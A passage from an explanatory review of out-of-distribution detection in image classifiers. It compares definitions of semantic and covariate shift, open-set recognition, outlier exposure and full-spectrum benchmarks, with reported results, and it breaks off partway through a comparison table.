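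The definitions still have two gaps. First, the traffic restriction changes how often each value of Y_S occurs, so it still counts as semantic shift, and the definition needs the same correction as the one based on P(Y). The second gap comes from checking the two sets separately. Suppose half the training pictures show cars by day and half show bicycles by night, while in use half show cars by night and half show bicycles by day. Cars and bicycles are still split 50/50, as are day and night. By the definitions nothing has shifted, even though every picture in use combines a vehicle and a time of day that the network has never seen together. Detecting this change requires comparing the joint distribution of Y_S and Y_C between training and use. Wang and colleagues concede that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" of distribution shift and present theirs as a simple one.

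The table applies five definitions of semantic shift to the four changes.

| What has to change | Source | Horse | Snow | New class shares | Scooters relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class shares | Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The labels for given pictures, with the pictures fixed | Wang and colleagues, first version | No | No | No | Yes |
| The labels for given pictures, whether or not the pictures change | *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* | Intended, but undefined | No | For ambiguous pictures | Yes |
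| The distribution of semantic attributes | Wang and colleagues, second version | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The set of classes, which gains a member | Jaziri and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the last definition applies to the horse alone, the case most researchers mean by "semantic shift". The snow is classified the same way under all five definitions, provided the class proportions don't change when it falls.

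### How the line depends on the task

In the attribute model, whether a change is a semantic or covariate shift depends on how the engineer sorts the attributes, which in turn depends on the label set. A camera that counts cars can treat paint as a condition, since a green car is still a car. But if a camera counts taxis by firm, and the firms in its label set paint their cars yellow or black, a third firm's green taxis are a new class. If the training data had no poodles, the same picture of a poodle is a covariate shift for a classifier that separates dogs from cats and a semantic shift for one that identifies breeds.

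Ahmed and Courville made this argument early, in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019). They complained that researchers using density models presented OOD detection without reference to any downstream task, and they called the problem without such a context "too broad to be meaningful". Someone has to specify which variations matter, because users don't usually care about all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) builds its categories on the same principle. A known object against a new background should not be OOD for an object recognition system, but the background is what a scene classifier is meant to recognise. The survey also adds a third type, contextual shift, to the usual two.

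The label set may not determine whether a shift is semantic or covariate either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on two classes, dogs and vehicles. The training data would fit a boundary between animals and vehicles equally well. A cat belongs to a new class if the classes are dogs and vehicles, but it is an unusual member of a known class if they are animals and vehicles. They call the latter case a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". If the classifier labels a cat "dog", one engineer may see a failure to reject and another a sensible generalisation.

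They ran into the problem while building their own benchmark. Its known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, and they wanted new classes from the much larger ImageNet-21K that differed in meaning and in as little else as possible. Both collections organise their labels in a tree, from general terms to specific ones. For each known class, they found the most general label that still kept it apart from the other known classes and treated everything under that label as known, which removes the cat in the toy example. They also removed every class under "organism", because the tree doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more checking the images. They removed pairs such as violin and viola, because people can hardly tell them apart in photographs. This left 637 new classes and 31,807 images.

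Conditions depend on context as much as classes do. *Out of Context* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, argues that unless a system observes or infers the context, it can't tell from the data alone which variations come from a change of regime and which are real abnormalities. A gate might be open because of the daytime policy or because it is broken, and the camera image is the same either way.

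### Grading both shifts on an eight-by-eight grid

When the line is hard to draw, researchers can measure distance instead. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding whether an image is OOD to the old puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. In one of their examples, "African bush elephant" counts as a new class even though "African elephant" is a known class. In another, a picture labelled "athlete" shows the athlete wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class. They graded the images of ImageNet-21K by their distance from ImageNet-1K, with separate grades for meaning and appearance.

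The grading relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called features, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. The method has four steps:

1. Long and colleagues wrote texts that join a label to a style, in the manner of "a sketch of a violin".
2. They trained a rotation of CLIP's features so that the first half responds when the label changes and stays put when the style changes, while the second half does the opposite.
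3. They applied the same rotation to images, which is possible because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space.
4. For each test image, they measured the distance to its neighbours in ImageNet-1K, once in each half. (They used the tenth-nearest neighbour to reduce noise.) They then cut each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 cells.

They tested the separation by classifying ImageNet-1K images using one half of the features at a time. The semantic half got 67.5% right, against 70.1% for the full features, and the covariate half got 7.3%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some information about class. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of known classes, the semantic half did slightly better than the full features (66.8% against 64.8%), which suggests that the rotation removes style from the semantic half.

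Long and colleagues then ran eight detectors on a standard image network. For most of them, detection improved steeply with semantic distance. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose by about 5.6 points per semantic level, or nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. Covariate shift had a smaller effect, mostly in the other direction, and lowered the same AUROC by about 2 points per level. Two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, gained little more than a point per semantic level, so they probably respond to something else.

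The images are also spread unevenly across the grid. The fullest cell holds 840,241 images, the corner with the highest semantic and lowest covariate level holds 898, and the opposite corner holds none. In real photographs, unfamiliar things tend to come with an unfamiliar look. Natural data are scarcest for the clean cases that the definitions describe, where there is a large change of one kind and none of the other.

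To fill the gaps, Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, with 5,000 images per cell. This changed the covariate result, as five of the eight detectors now flagged images more easily as the style became stranger. For the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each known class, the gain per level was slightly larger for style (2.9 points) than for meaning (2.7). Long and colleagues suggest that a mild change of style blurs the semantic features and makes detection harder, while a drastic one stands out by itself. They also think that generated images have patterns of their own that detectors pick up, so the synthetic results may not fully apply to photographs.

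Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's findings agree more with the synthetic half of the study than with the photographic half. They compared their new-class photographs with ImageNet-R, matching images by their distance from the training set as measured by a separate network. At equal distances, three newer detectors flagged renditions of known objects more readily than photographs of unknown ones. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence, but a detector called ViM went from ranking it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images to ranking it above only 62%. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, while ImageNet-R consists of them. Whether a detector responds mainly to meaning or to appearance depends on how much each varies in the test set.

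### Evidence that the two shifts need different detectors

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives the clearest evidence that the distinction has practical consequences. It assumes that the features of a text divide into semantic features φ_s, which depend on the label, and background features φ_b, which don't, and that the two sets are independent. For a classifier that judges whether reviews are positive, "beautifully" is semantic, and "movie" or "book" is background.

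They compare two types of detector. One uses a classifier's maximum softmax probability. The other uses a language model to estimate how probable the text itself is, word by word. A short derivation predicts how they should differ. By Bayes' rule, and because the two sets are independent,

P(y|x) ∝ P(φ_b|y) P(φ_s|y) P(y).

The background doesn't depend on the label, so the factor P(φ_b|y) is the same for every y and cancels out:

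P(y|x) ∝ P(φ_s|y) P(y).

An ideal classifier's confidence therefore contains no information about the background, however unusual the background is. The probability of the text, P(x) = P(φ_s) P(φ_b), depends on both the meaning φ_s and the background φ_b, so it helps detect changes in the background. When only the meaning changes, ordinary variation in the background makes the change harder to detect.

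Arora and colleagues found mostly the same pattern in real data when they tested 14 pairs of English datasets, two with semantic shifts and twelve with background shifts. When the training classes were five categories of news and the unknowns were the remaining categories, the classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of 79% and the language model 60%. When the training set was film reviews and the OOD texts were reviews of businesses, the language model reached 99% and the classifier's confidence only 58%. The language model scored higher on eleven of the twelve background pairs, and the exception was a pair of datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

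The film-review classifier was right about 94.4% of the business reviews, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews, so its high confidence was justified and the 58% is less of a failure than it looks. Background shift can also reduce accuracy, as it did for another classifier in the study, which fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Whether a detector should reject the business reviews at all is a separate question.

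The evidence is limited because only two pairs test semantic shift and the models are small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. Arora and colleagues also tried larger models on one pair, and the bigger classifier closed most of the gap on background shift, perhaps because it had learned some background features along with the semantic ones. Independence is also a strong assumption. For example, there are fewer bicycles on the road when it snows.

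Both detectors did poorly on texts written to expose weaknesses. When a test set added "and true is true" five times to each example, the language model's AUROC fell to 20%, far below chance, because repetition makes a text easy to predict and it therefore looks normal. In another set, people had changed as few words as possible in film reviews to reverse their verdicts. The AUROC was 54% for the language model and 64% for the classifier's confidence. Arora and colleagues count this second set as a semantic shift because the words that decide the label have changed. But every edited review is still positive or negative, so the set has no semantic shift under any definition based on new classes.

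### Proposals to go beyond two types

Some recent authors keep the two categories but doubt that they usually occur separately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists covariate, semantic and label shift separately, but notes that some changes in how people operate an autonomous system cause both covariate and semantic shift. For example, if an engineer moves a road camera from a city to a mountain village, it will record both snow (covariate shift) and cattle (semantic shift).

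Jaziri and colleagues think two categories are too few. An operator might want to clean up a noisy image but discard a corrupted one, even though both are changes of appearance, and might want to retrain on a new class. They therefore treat each kind of corruption and each outside dataset as a separate family. They also argue that a single detection score can't distinguish the families. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, several detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones very well, but the scores for different families overlapped heavily, though butterfly photographs and handwritten digits scored as stranger than flipped or slightly altered CIFAR-10 images.

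They support this with a proof based on the fact that a score maps many different pictures to the same number. Suppose a red car and a blue car both score 0.3. If red cars become more common and blue cars become rarer by the same amount, the distribution of pictures changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. More than one such shift is possible, and no test based on that score can detect them or tell them apart. The theorem holds for almost any score, but it only guarantees that some such pair of shifts exists. The shifts in the proof only change how often familiar pictures occur, so the proof doesn't show that a particular detector will confuse snow with horses. The overlapping scores are better evidence for that.

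Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. DISC records how an image changes at several stages of this process with several measures of similarity, producing a list of numbers instead of one score. The measures complement each other. In a test with butterflies as the training class, a measure that compares structure separated out flipped and partly blacked-out images, while a measure that approximates human perception was better at separating out CIFAR images. DISC detected OOD inputs at least as well as leading methods and could also classify the kind of shift.

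Aldomà and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no judgement with a matter of degree. They separate uncertainty about the label, P(y|x), from what they call domain uncertainty, which is about how plausible the input is under the training distribution, P(x). A good estimate of P(x) could fall gradually as snow gets deeper. Uncertainty about the label is a poor substitute because it has a ceiling. With five equally weighted models, for example, disagreement about the class can add at most the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Moderate and extreme shifts can therefore have similar values.

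They acknowledge that estimating P(x) for images is very hard, and that generative models sometimes assign OOD images a higher probability than the training data. Even a perfect estimate would not identify the type of shift, because a car buried in snow and a horse could be equally improbable.

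## Do open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection study different problems?

Yang and colleagues place open-set recognition and OOD detection side by side in their taxonomy because both require a system to classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from new ones. Researchers still publish under the two names and use separate tests. If the problem is the same, a method that does well in one field should also do well in the other. Wang and colleagues checked this by running each field's methods on the other's tests. The methods mostly transfer, and the two fields differ more in their tests than in the problem they study.

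### The case for one problem, and three differences

Yang and colleagues argue that open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection both try to detect semantic shift and differ only in their benchmarking conventions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, also treats them as two formulations of the same task. Both fields use the maximum softmax probability as a baseline.

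Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Open-Set Recognition*. They reserve open-set recognition for new classes and say that OOD detection covers every kind of shift, including changes in low-level features. By their definitions, an OOD detector may flag a car because it is covered in snow, but an open-set detector should not. Part of the dispute is whether to define OOD detection by its name or by what most of its researchers do, which is look for new classes.

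Even Yang and colleagues acknowledge three differences. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers pair different datasets. OOD researchers often train with example outliers, which open-set researchers avoid. OOD detection also covers more tasks, such as multi-label classification, where "car" and "bicycle" can both be correct for one photograph. Zhang and colleagues extend OOD detection to regression. For example, if a model predicts how positive a film review is, a sentence unrelated to films is OOD.

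The difference in breadth of tasks matters least to this question, because a broader field can still include the same problem. Open-set recognition avoids training on outliers for a theoretical reason that goes back to its first formal definition.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from any known example "open space" and argue that nobody has a good basis for assigning a label there. For a single class, such as cars, let f(x) be 1 if the classifier labels the input x a car and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and all the training cars. The open-space risk is

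R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

The numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier labels "car", and the denominator is the total volume it labels "car". *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines "far" precisely by drawing a small ball of fixed radius around each training example. Open space is everything outside all the balls.

Suppose there are only two features, so that volume becomes area. S has an area of 100, and the small balls around the training cars cover 10. A linear classifier that labels half of S "car" covers an area of 50, of which 40 is open space, so its risk is 0.8. To reduce this, Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary beyond the training cars, which leaves a slab. If the slab has an area of 20, the risk falls to 0.5. These values depend on the size of S, and doubling its radius raises the linear classifier's risk to 0.95.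 The risk stays the same however large S becomes only if the classifier confines "car" to a bounded region.

A classifier could reduce the risk to zero by accepting only inputs that almost match a training example, but it would then reject most new cars. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimizing a sum,

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight.

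Bendale and Boult prove that a rejection threshold can limit open-space risk if the score falls with distance from the known examples, although they concede that the threshold for zero risk may leave a classifier that hardly generalizes. The maximum softmax probability gives no such guarantee, because it can keep growing as an input moves away from all the data. For example, if a linear classifier gives an input a raw score of x for "car" and −x for "bicycle", the probability of "car" is 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5. Bendale and Boult also warn that thresholding the output of a convolutional network doesn't control the risk. *Towards Open Set* (2016) introduces OpenMax, a layer that uses the network's internal activations to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and proves that the layer's open-space risk is bounded.

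This theory explains the reluctance to use outside data. The integral weights all regions of open space equally because nobody knows where the unknown classes will appear. Training on pictures of horses may teach a classifier not to assign known classes to the region where horses lie, but it guarantees nothing about kangaroos. Yang and colleagues say that open-set research discourages extra data because it wants a guaranteed bound. But this is more a norm than a logical requirement, since Scheirer and colleagues' definition allows training on negative examples from other known classes, and a collection of outliers could count as more of those. The definition only requires that the unknown classes first appear in testing.

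Zhang and colleagues also make open-space risk the objective of OOD detection, but they change the formula. If a detector accepts a fraction a of the OOD inputs and a fraction b of the in-distribution inputs, they define the risk as a / (a + b). A detector that accepts 20% of OOD inputs and 95% of in-distribution inputs has a risk of 0.2 / 1.15, or about 17%. A region of open space now adds to the risk only if OOD inputs fall in it, so examples of likely outliers become useful. "Open-space risk" therefore refers to a volume in open-set recognition and a probability in OOD detection, which explains why the two fields treat outside data differently.

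### Training with example outliers

The best-known way to use outside data is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019. The engineer collects images that belong to none of the known classes and mixes them into training. The network learns to classify the known images as usual, but on the outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. With K classes and probabilities p₁ to p_K, a standard penalty for an uneven spread is

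(1/K) Σ ln( (1/K) / p_k ).

The road camera's software assigned the horse probabilities of about 2% for car, 5% for bicycle and 94% for pedestrian. If that picture were among the training outliers, its penalty would be about 1.3, falling to zero if each class had a probability of one third. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of this penalty. After training, the maximum softmax probability should be close to its minimum, 1/K, for anything that resembles the outliers.

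Yang and colleagues describe several variants. Some add an extra "none of these" class, some search a large collection for the most informative outliers, and others remove examples of known classes from that collection. A more recent variant trains on the unlabelled data that a deployed system already receives. For example, a road camera's own recordings cost almost nothing and should resemble its future recordings more closely than photographs from the internet do.

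Outlier exposure also makes it easy to build a meaningless test, because if the training and test outliers share classes, the detector only has to recognize classes it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. Version 1.5 requires the two sets to have no classes in common.

### Each field's methods on the other's benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, in three ways:

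- ordinary training on the known classes
- ARPL+CS, an open-set method that learns points representing what each class is not and generates confusing examples to stand in for unknown classes
- outlier exposure, using 300,000 miscellaneous images as the outliers

They combined these with about a dozen scoring rules, including the maximum logit, which Vaze and colleagues had proposed for open-set recognition. The maximum logit is the largest raw score before the softmax, so it keeps information about the scores' overall size that the softmax discards. The horse's raw scores were 1, 2 and 5. A clear picture of a pedestrian might produce 11, 12 and 15. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so it gives the top class 94% in both cases, whereas the maximum logits are 5 and 15. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker internal features, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason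 such scores work well.

For the OOD benchmarks, one network learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The unknown images came from six sets: house numbers, textures, places, and three sets of scenes. For the open-set benchmarks, a new network learned part of the classes each time:

- CIFAR-10: six classes known, four unknown
- CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50: four CIFAR-10 classes known, and 10 or 50 classes from the related CIFAR-100 unknown
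- TinyImageNet: 20 classes known, 180 unknown

The table gives average AUROCs in percent over five runs.

| Training | Score | OOD benchmarks | Open-set benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum softmax | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary | Maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| ARPL+CS | Maximum softmax | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| ARPL+CS | Maximum logit | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Maximum softmax | 98.6 | 93.2 |
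| Outlier exposure | Maximum logit | 98.6 | 93.6 |

These results support the view that the two fields study the same problem. The maximum logit, which came from open-set research, also helps on OOD benchmarks, and outlier exposure, which came from OOD research, has the best open-set averages in the table. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between open-set and OOD performance.

There are exceptions, such as the GradNorm score, which with outlier exposure reached 99.4% on the OOD benchmarks but only 61% on the TinyImageNet open-set test. Outlier exposure's open-set advantage comes entirely from the three CIFAR tests. On TinyImageNet, the maximum logit reached 80.2% with outlier exposure and 81.3% without it.

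The agreement probably comes partly from the quality of the underlying classifier. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC across the standard open-set benchmarks. They raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7% by improving ordinary training. The best specialized method in their comparison had a reported AUROC of 79.3%. Earlier papers often left out accuracy on known classes, so some of the progress they credited to open-set methods may have come from better classifiers.

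### Why outlier exposure fell behind at larger scale

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a larger network, ResNet-50, on harder tests. Two tests change the appearance of known ImageNet classes, through corruptions such as blur and noise or artistic renditions. The others contain new classes of birds, cars, aircraft and general ImageNet objects. With the maximum logit as the score, ordinary training averaged 82.7% and ARPL+CS 80.3%. Outlier exposure averaged 78.9% with outliers from Places, a collection of scene photographs, and 71.5% with outliers from YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web images.

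Those last two averages don't match the individual results published alongside them, which average 79.1% and 74.0%. The ranking is the same either way. But with Places as the outliers, outlier exposure slightly beat ordinary training on the new ImageNet classes, by 82.4% to 80.3% on the easier set and 75.6% to 75.1% on the harder one.

Their explanation is that outlier exposure works when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. They measured the distance from each test set to the outlier collection in the network's feature space, and detection got worse as the distance grew. In the small tests, the training images most similar to an OOD image usually came from the outlier collection, but this was not consistently true in the large tests. ImageNet is so varied that it is hard to find a collection covering everything outside it.

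A correlation with distance could have other causes, but another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. They repeated the small tests with YFCC15M in place of the 300,000 miscellaneous images. The maximum logit's average on the OOD benchmarks only fell from 98.6% to 97.6%, still well above ordinary training. On the open-set benchmarks, it fell from 93.6% to 88.6%, below the 90.3% of ordinary training. Training with poorly matched outliers therefore still helped the network detect images from another dataset, but made it worse at detecting new classes within the same kind of data.

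### How pairing datasets mixes both shifts

One reason for that difference is that two datasets rarely differ only in their classes. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, while the house numbers are close-ups of digits with different colours, edges and backgrounds. A detector can separate the two without recognising animals, so it may be detecting a covariate shift that accompanies the new classes.

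Wang and colleagues looked for this inside the network. Early layers of an image network mostly respond to edges and textures, and later layers to objects. For unknown classes from CIFAR-10 itself, the strongest activations were much like those for known classes in the early layers and diverged only in later ones. The activations for the house numbers already differed in the early layers. For some datasets, including the house numbers, the activations became more similar to those for known classes in later layers.

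Splitting one dataset only partly solves the problem. Vaze and colleagues criticize CIFAR+10, where a network might learn aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bees, porcupines and babies. Four classes are too few to teach the network what counts as a class, and nobody can tell whether it rejects a bee because the bee belongs to a new class or because the image has different colours and a different background.

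Dataset pairs can also overlap in their labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that one set of "unknown" images for ImageNet includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class. Another benchmark counts "basin" as unknown and "lakeside" as known, but many pictures of the two are indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from a collection of places because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. Such errors lower the scores of good detectors. If 10% of the "unknown" images show known classes and look like ordinary examples of them, even a perfect detector can only reach an AUROC of about 95%.

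### Two attempts to isolate new classes

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test the detection of new classes while keeping other differences between the images as small as possible. Three of its four parts use datasets of closely related classes: bird species, car models and aircraft variants. In the bird dataset, every new class is another kind of bird, and a classifier trained on 100 species has had a fair chance to learn which features distinguish them.

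Vaze and colleagues also graded the unknown classes by difficulty. The bird pictures are labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They averaged these labels over each species to get 312 frequencies, then compared the frequencies to measure how similar two species are. They sorted the 100 unknown species into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones, where the hard ones most resemble a known species. For ImageNet, they ranked classes by their distance from the known classes in ImageNet's tree of labels and picked 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones.

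This grading replaces a cruder measure from Scheirer and colleagues, called openness:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes) ).

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. With six known digits and four unknown classes, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%, whether the unknowns are other digits or items of clothing. The formula ignores how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, but similarity had a larger effect than the number of unknown classes in the ImageNet tests. The maximum logit's AUROC was 78.7% on the easy unknown classes and 72.8% on the hard ones, which are more similar to the known classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced performance by only about 0.6 points.

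ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky selected from the larger ImageNet collection, complements that benchmark. Its images come from the same collection process as the known ones, and its selection rules remove ambiguous labels that selecting by distance in the tree can miss. However, it excludes all new animals and plants, so it can't be used to test how a detector would handle an unfamiliar bird.

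### What modern detectors respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet. They compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, an earlier set of new classes from another source of photographs. They also tested whether the detectors scored photographs of new classes as stranger than sketches of known classes, as a detector of new classes should. The table shows average AUROCs in percent for four of the detectors.

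| Detector | New classes from another source (OpenImage-O) | New classes from the same source (ImageNet-OOD) | New-class photographs against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |

On OpenImage-O, the three newer detectors beat the 2016 baseline by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the nine detectors beat the baseline by as much as one point, averaged over the 13 networks. The difference may arise because the detectors tend to score a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of an unfamiliar one, as shown by the last column, where all four values are below 50%. For ViM, this happens in about 68% of pairs. The images on which ViM's scores differed most from the baseline's suggest that it tends to flag pictures that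 look like textures, while ASH-B tends to flag pictures that look like text. Some of the newer methods' apparent progress at detecting new classes was therefore probably progress at detecting images from an unfamiliar source.

Tests on untrained networks support the same conclusion. A network with random weights has learned no classes, so nothing is in-distribution for it, and a sound detector should score close to 50% on any test. The detectors did score near 50% on photographs of new classes, but they confidently flagged blurred images of known classes as OOD and ranked noisy ones as more normal than the originals. Their scores therefore respond to an image's texture even when the network has learned nothing about its content.

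OpenMax, the open-set method with the proof of bounded risk, shows the same pattern. On a single network, it beat the maximum softmax probability by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O but by only 1.0 on ImageNet-OOD. So a method's field of origin is a poor guide to its performance, and the source of the test images is a better one. Where both fields look for new classes in image classification, they study the same problem. But a high score on a traditional OOD benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will do well on an open-set one, because much of the score may come from detecting the images' unfamiliar look rather than their new classes.

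*SphOR* (2025), which proposes an open-set training method, still calls semantic shift a key factor separating open-set recognition from general OOD detection. It adopts the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but results on that benchmark alone can't confirm or refute Wang and colleagues' findings about transfer between the fields or about outlier exposure.

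## Should a detector reject a known class seen under new conditions?

Many modern detectors respond more to an image's unfamiliar appearance than to unfamiliar content. Whether that is a fault depends on how a detector should treat a known class that looks different. For example, a road camera may photograph a snow-covered car that looks unlike any car in its classifier's training images. The classifier may well still label it correctly, since cars are a known class. A detector that flags the image has found a real change, but may also have blocked a correct answer.

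Researchers take four positions on inputs that show a known class under new conditions. Some leave these inputs out of the test. Others hold that a detector should accept them all, reject them all, or reject only those that the classifier gets wrong.

### Three rules that ignore the classifier

Most OOD research tests only whether a detector can spot new classes and leaves out known classes seen under new conditions. This keeps the task simple, but it lets a detector succeed by picking up differences in style rather than content. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built a score from the means and standard deviations of the features in a network's first layer, which reflect an image's style and contain little information about what it shows. In the usual test with MNIST digits as the known classes, this score reached an AUROC of at least 99.79% on each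 of six outside datasets.

Yang, Zhou and Liu want detectors to accept every known class, however much its appearance has changed, and to flag only new classes. They call this full-spectrum OOD detection. Their main argument is that the goal of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training data, and a benchmark that rewards flagging a familiar object under new lighting works against it. Zhang and colleagues, who added the setting to their OpenOOD benchmark, give two more reasons. The first is that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. The second is that systems usually withhold an answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging changed inputs discards answers the classifier might have gotten right.

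Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, treat every change as a reason for caution, because new classes and new conditions can both make a classifier fail silently. They use one yes-or-no variable, d, to record whether an input comes from the training distribution. In their example, DomainNet images show the same classes in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. They split the classes into two groups and count only photographs of the first group as in-distribution. A sketch of a known class is then out-of-distribution, just like a photograph of an unknown one.

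The variable also gives them an explanation of overconfidence. An ordinary classifier takes for granted that its input is in-distribution, so its output is really a conditional probability:

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x).

Suppose a strange picture has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution, and a 0.09 probability of both being in-distribution and showing a pedestrian. The classifier's output for "pedestrian" is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, because it is calculated as if the picture were certainly in-distribution.

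Hsu and colleagues try to separate the two quantities by computing the raw score for each class i as h_i(x) / g(x), where g lies between 0 and 1. Training can increase the correct class's score by raising h_i or lowering g. For a typical training picture, h_i rises easily, while for an unusual one, training tends to lower g instead. After training, they use either the largest h_i or g alone as the detection score. The method needs no example outliers, but they acknowledge that the structure encourages this split without guaranteeing it.

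They also acknowledge that the model generally can't tell a new class from a new condition. An operator who receives an alarm wouldn't know whether a horse or snow triggered it.

### How much detectors lose when they must accept changed inputs

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks to test the accept-all rule. In the first, a network trained on MNIST should accept digits from two other sources, photographed house numbers and the USPS collection, but flag images such as printed letters. With only MNIST digits as the known inputs, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.8% on the letters. When the known inputs also included digits from the other two sources, the AUROC fell to 32.5%, which means the detector usually ranked a letter as more normal than a digit.

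The size of that fall depends heavily on the mix of test images. The known inputs are 10,000 MNIST digits and 35,330 digits from the other two sources, so the AUROC mainly measures whether letters get higher anomaly scores than house numbers. A white letter on black is much more like the network's MNIST training images than a colour photograph of a house number is.

Their remedy, a score called SEM, tries to subtract the effect of style. It assumes that an image's meaning x_s and style x_n are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Dividing the density of the whole image by the density of its style then leaves only the meaning:

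log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

For example, suppose a car has a meaning density of 0.1 and a horse 0.001, while a daytime scene has a style density of 0.1 and snow 0.001. A car in snow and a horse by day then both have a total density of 0.0001, so a detector based on p(x) can't separate them. Dividing p(x) by the style density p(x_n) gives the car a score of 0.1 and the horse 0.001. In practice, SEM estimates p(x) from the network's last features and p(x_n) from the first-layer statistics.

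SEM reached 96.7% on the letters in the full-spectrum test, but it ignores style, so it does much worse when style would have been a useful clue. On the older test without changed digits, its AUROC for texture images was 77.3%, against 99.3% for the maximum softmax probability. Wang and colleagues later ran SEM on three open-set tests built from CIFAR images, where it averaged 42.3% and the maximum softmax probability averaged 91.9%.

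The losses are smaller on ImageNet, but still large. Zhang and colleagues added three sets of images to the known inputs: corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection gathered in much the same way as the original. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the harder new classes. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first groups the classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result with the added images was 69.7%, from combining AugMix, which trains on altered copies of the images, with SHE, which compares an image's features with those of each class in the training data.

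The same experiment also shows a weakness in the accept-all rule. The classifier correctly labeled 76.2% of the ordinary images, but only about 54.4% of the ordinary and changed images combined. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these images, so nearly half of the accepted images would have wrong labels.

### Letting the classifier's mistakes decide

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the dispute has no general answer because the right decision depends on the classifier. A robust classifier should answer for the car in snow, and a weak one should not. They therefore give each test input x, with correct class y, a label z that depends on the classifier's answer f(x):

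- z = +1 if f(x) = y, so the detector should accept the input.
- z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y, so the detector should reject it.

This divides inputs from known classes into four groups, according to whether the input is ordinary or changed and whether the classifier gets it right. Inputs from new classes don't need dividing this way, because z is always −1 for them. For example, the classifier can't label a horse correctly if "horse" isn't one of its classes.

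The other positions then become special cases, each of which is correct for a particular kind of classifier or test.

| Position | Known class, usual conditions | Known class, new conditions | New class | When it agrees with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional OOD detection | Accept | Not tested | Reject | The classifier is always right on ordinary inputs, and no changed ones occur |
| Full-spectrum detection | Accept | Accept | Reject | The classifier is right on all known classes under any conditions |
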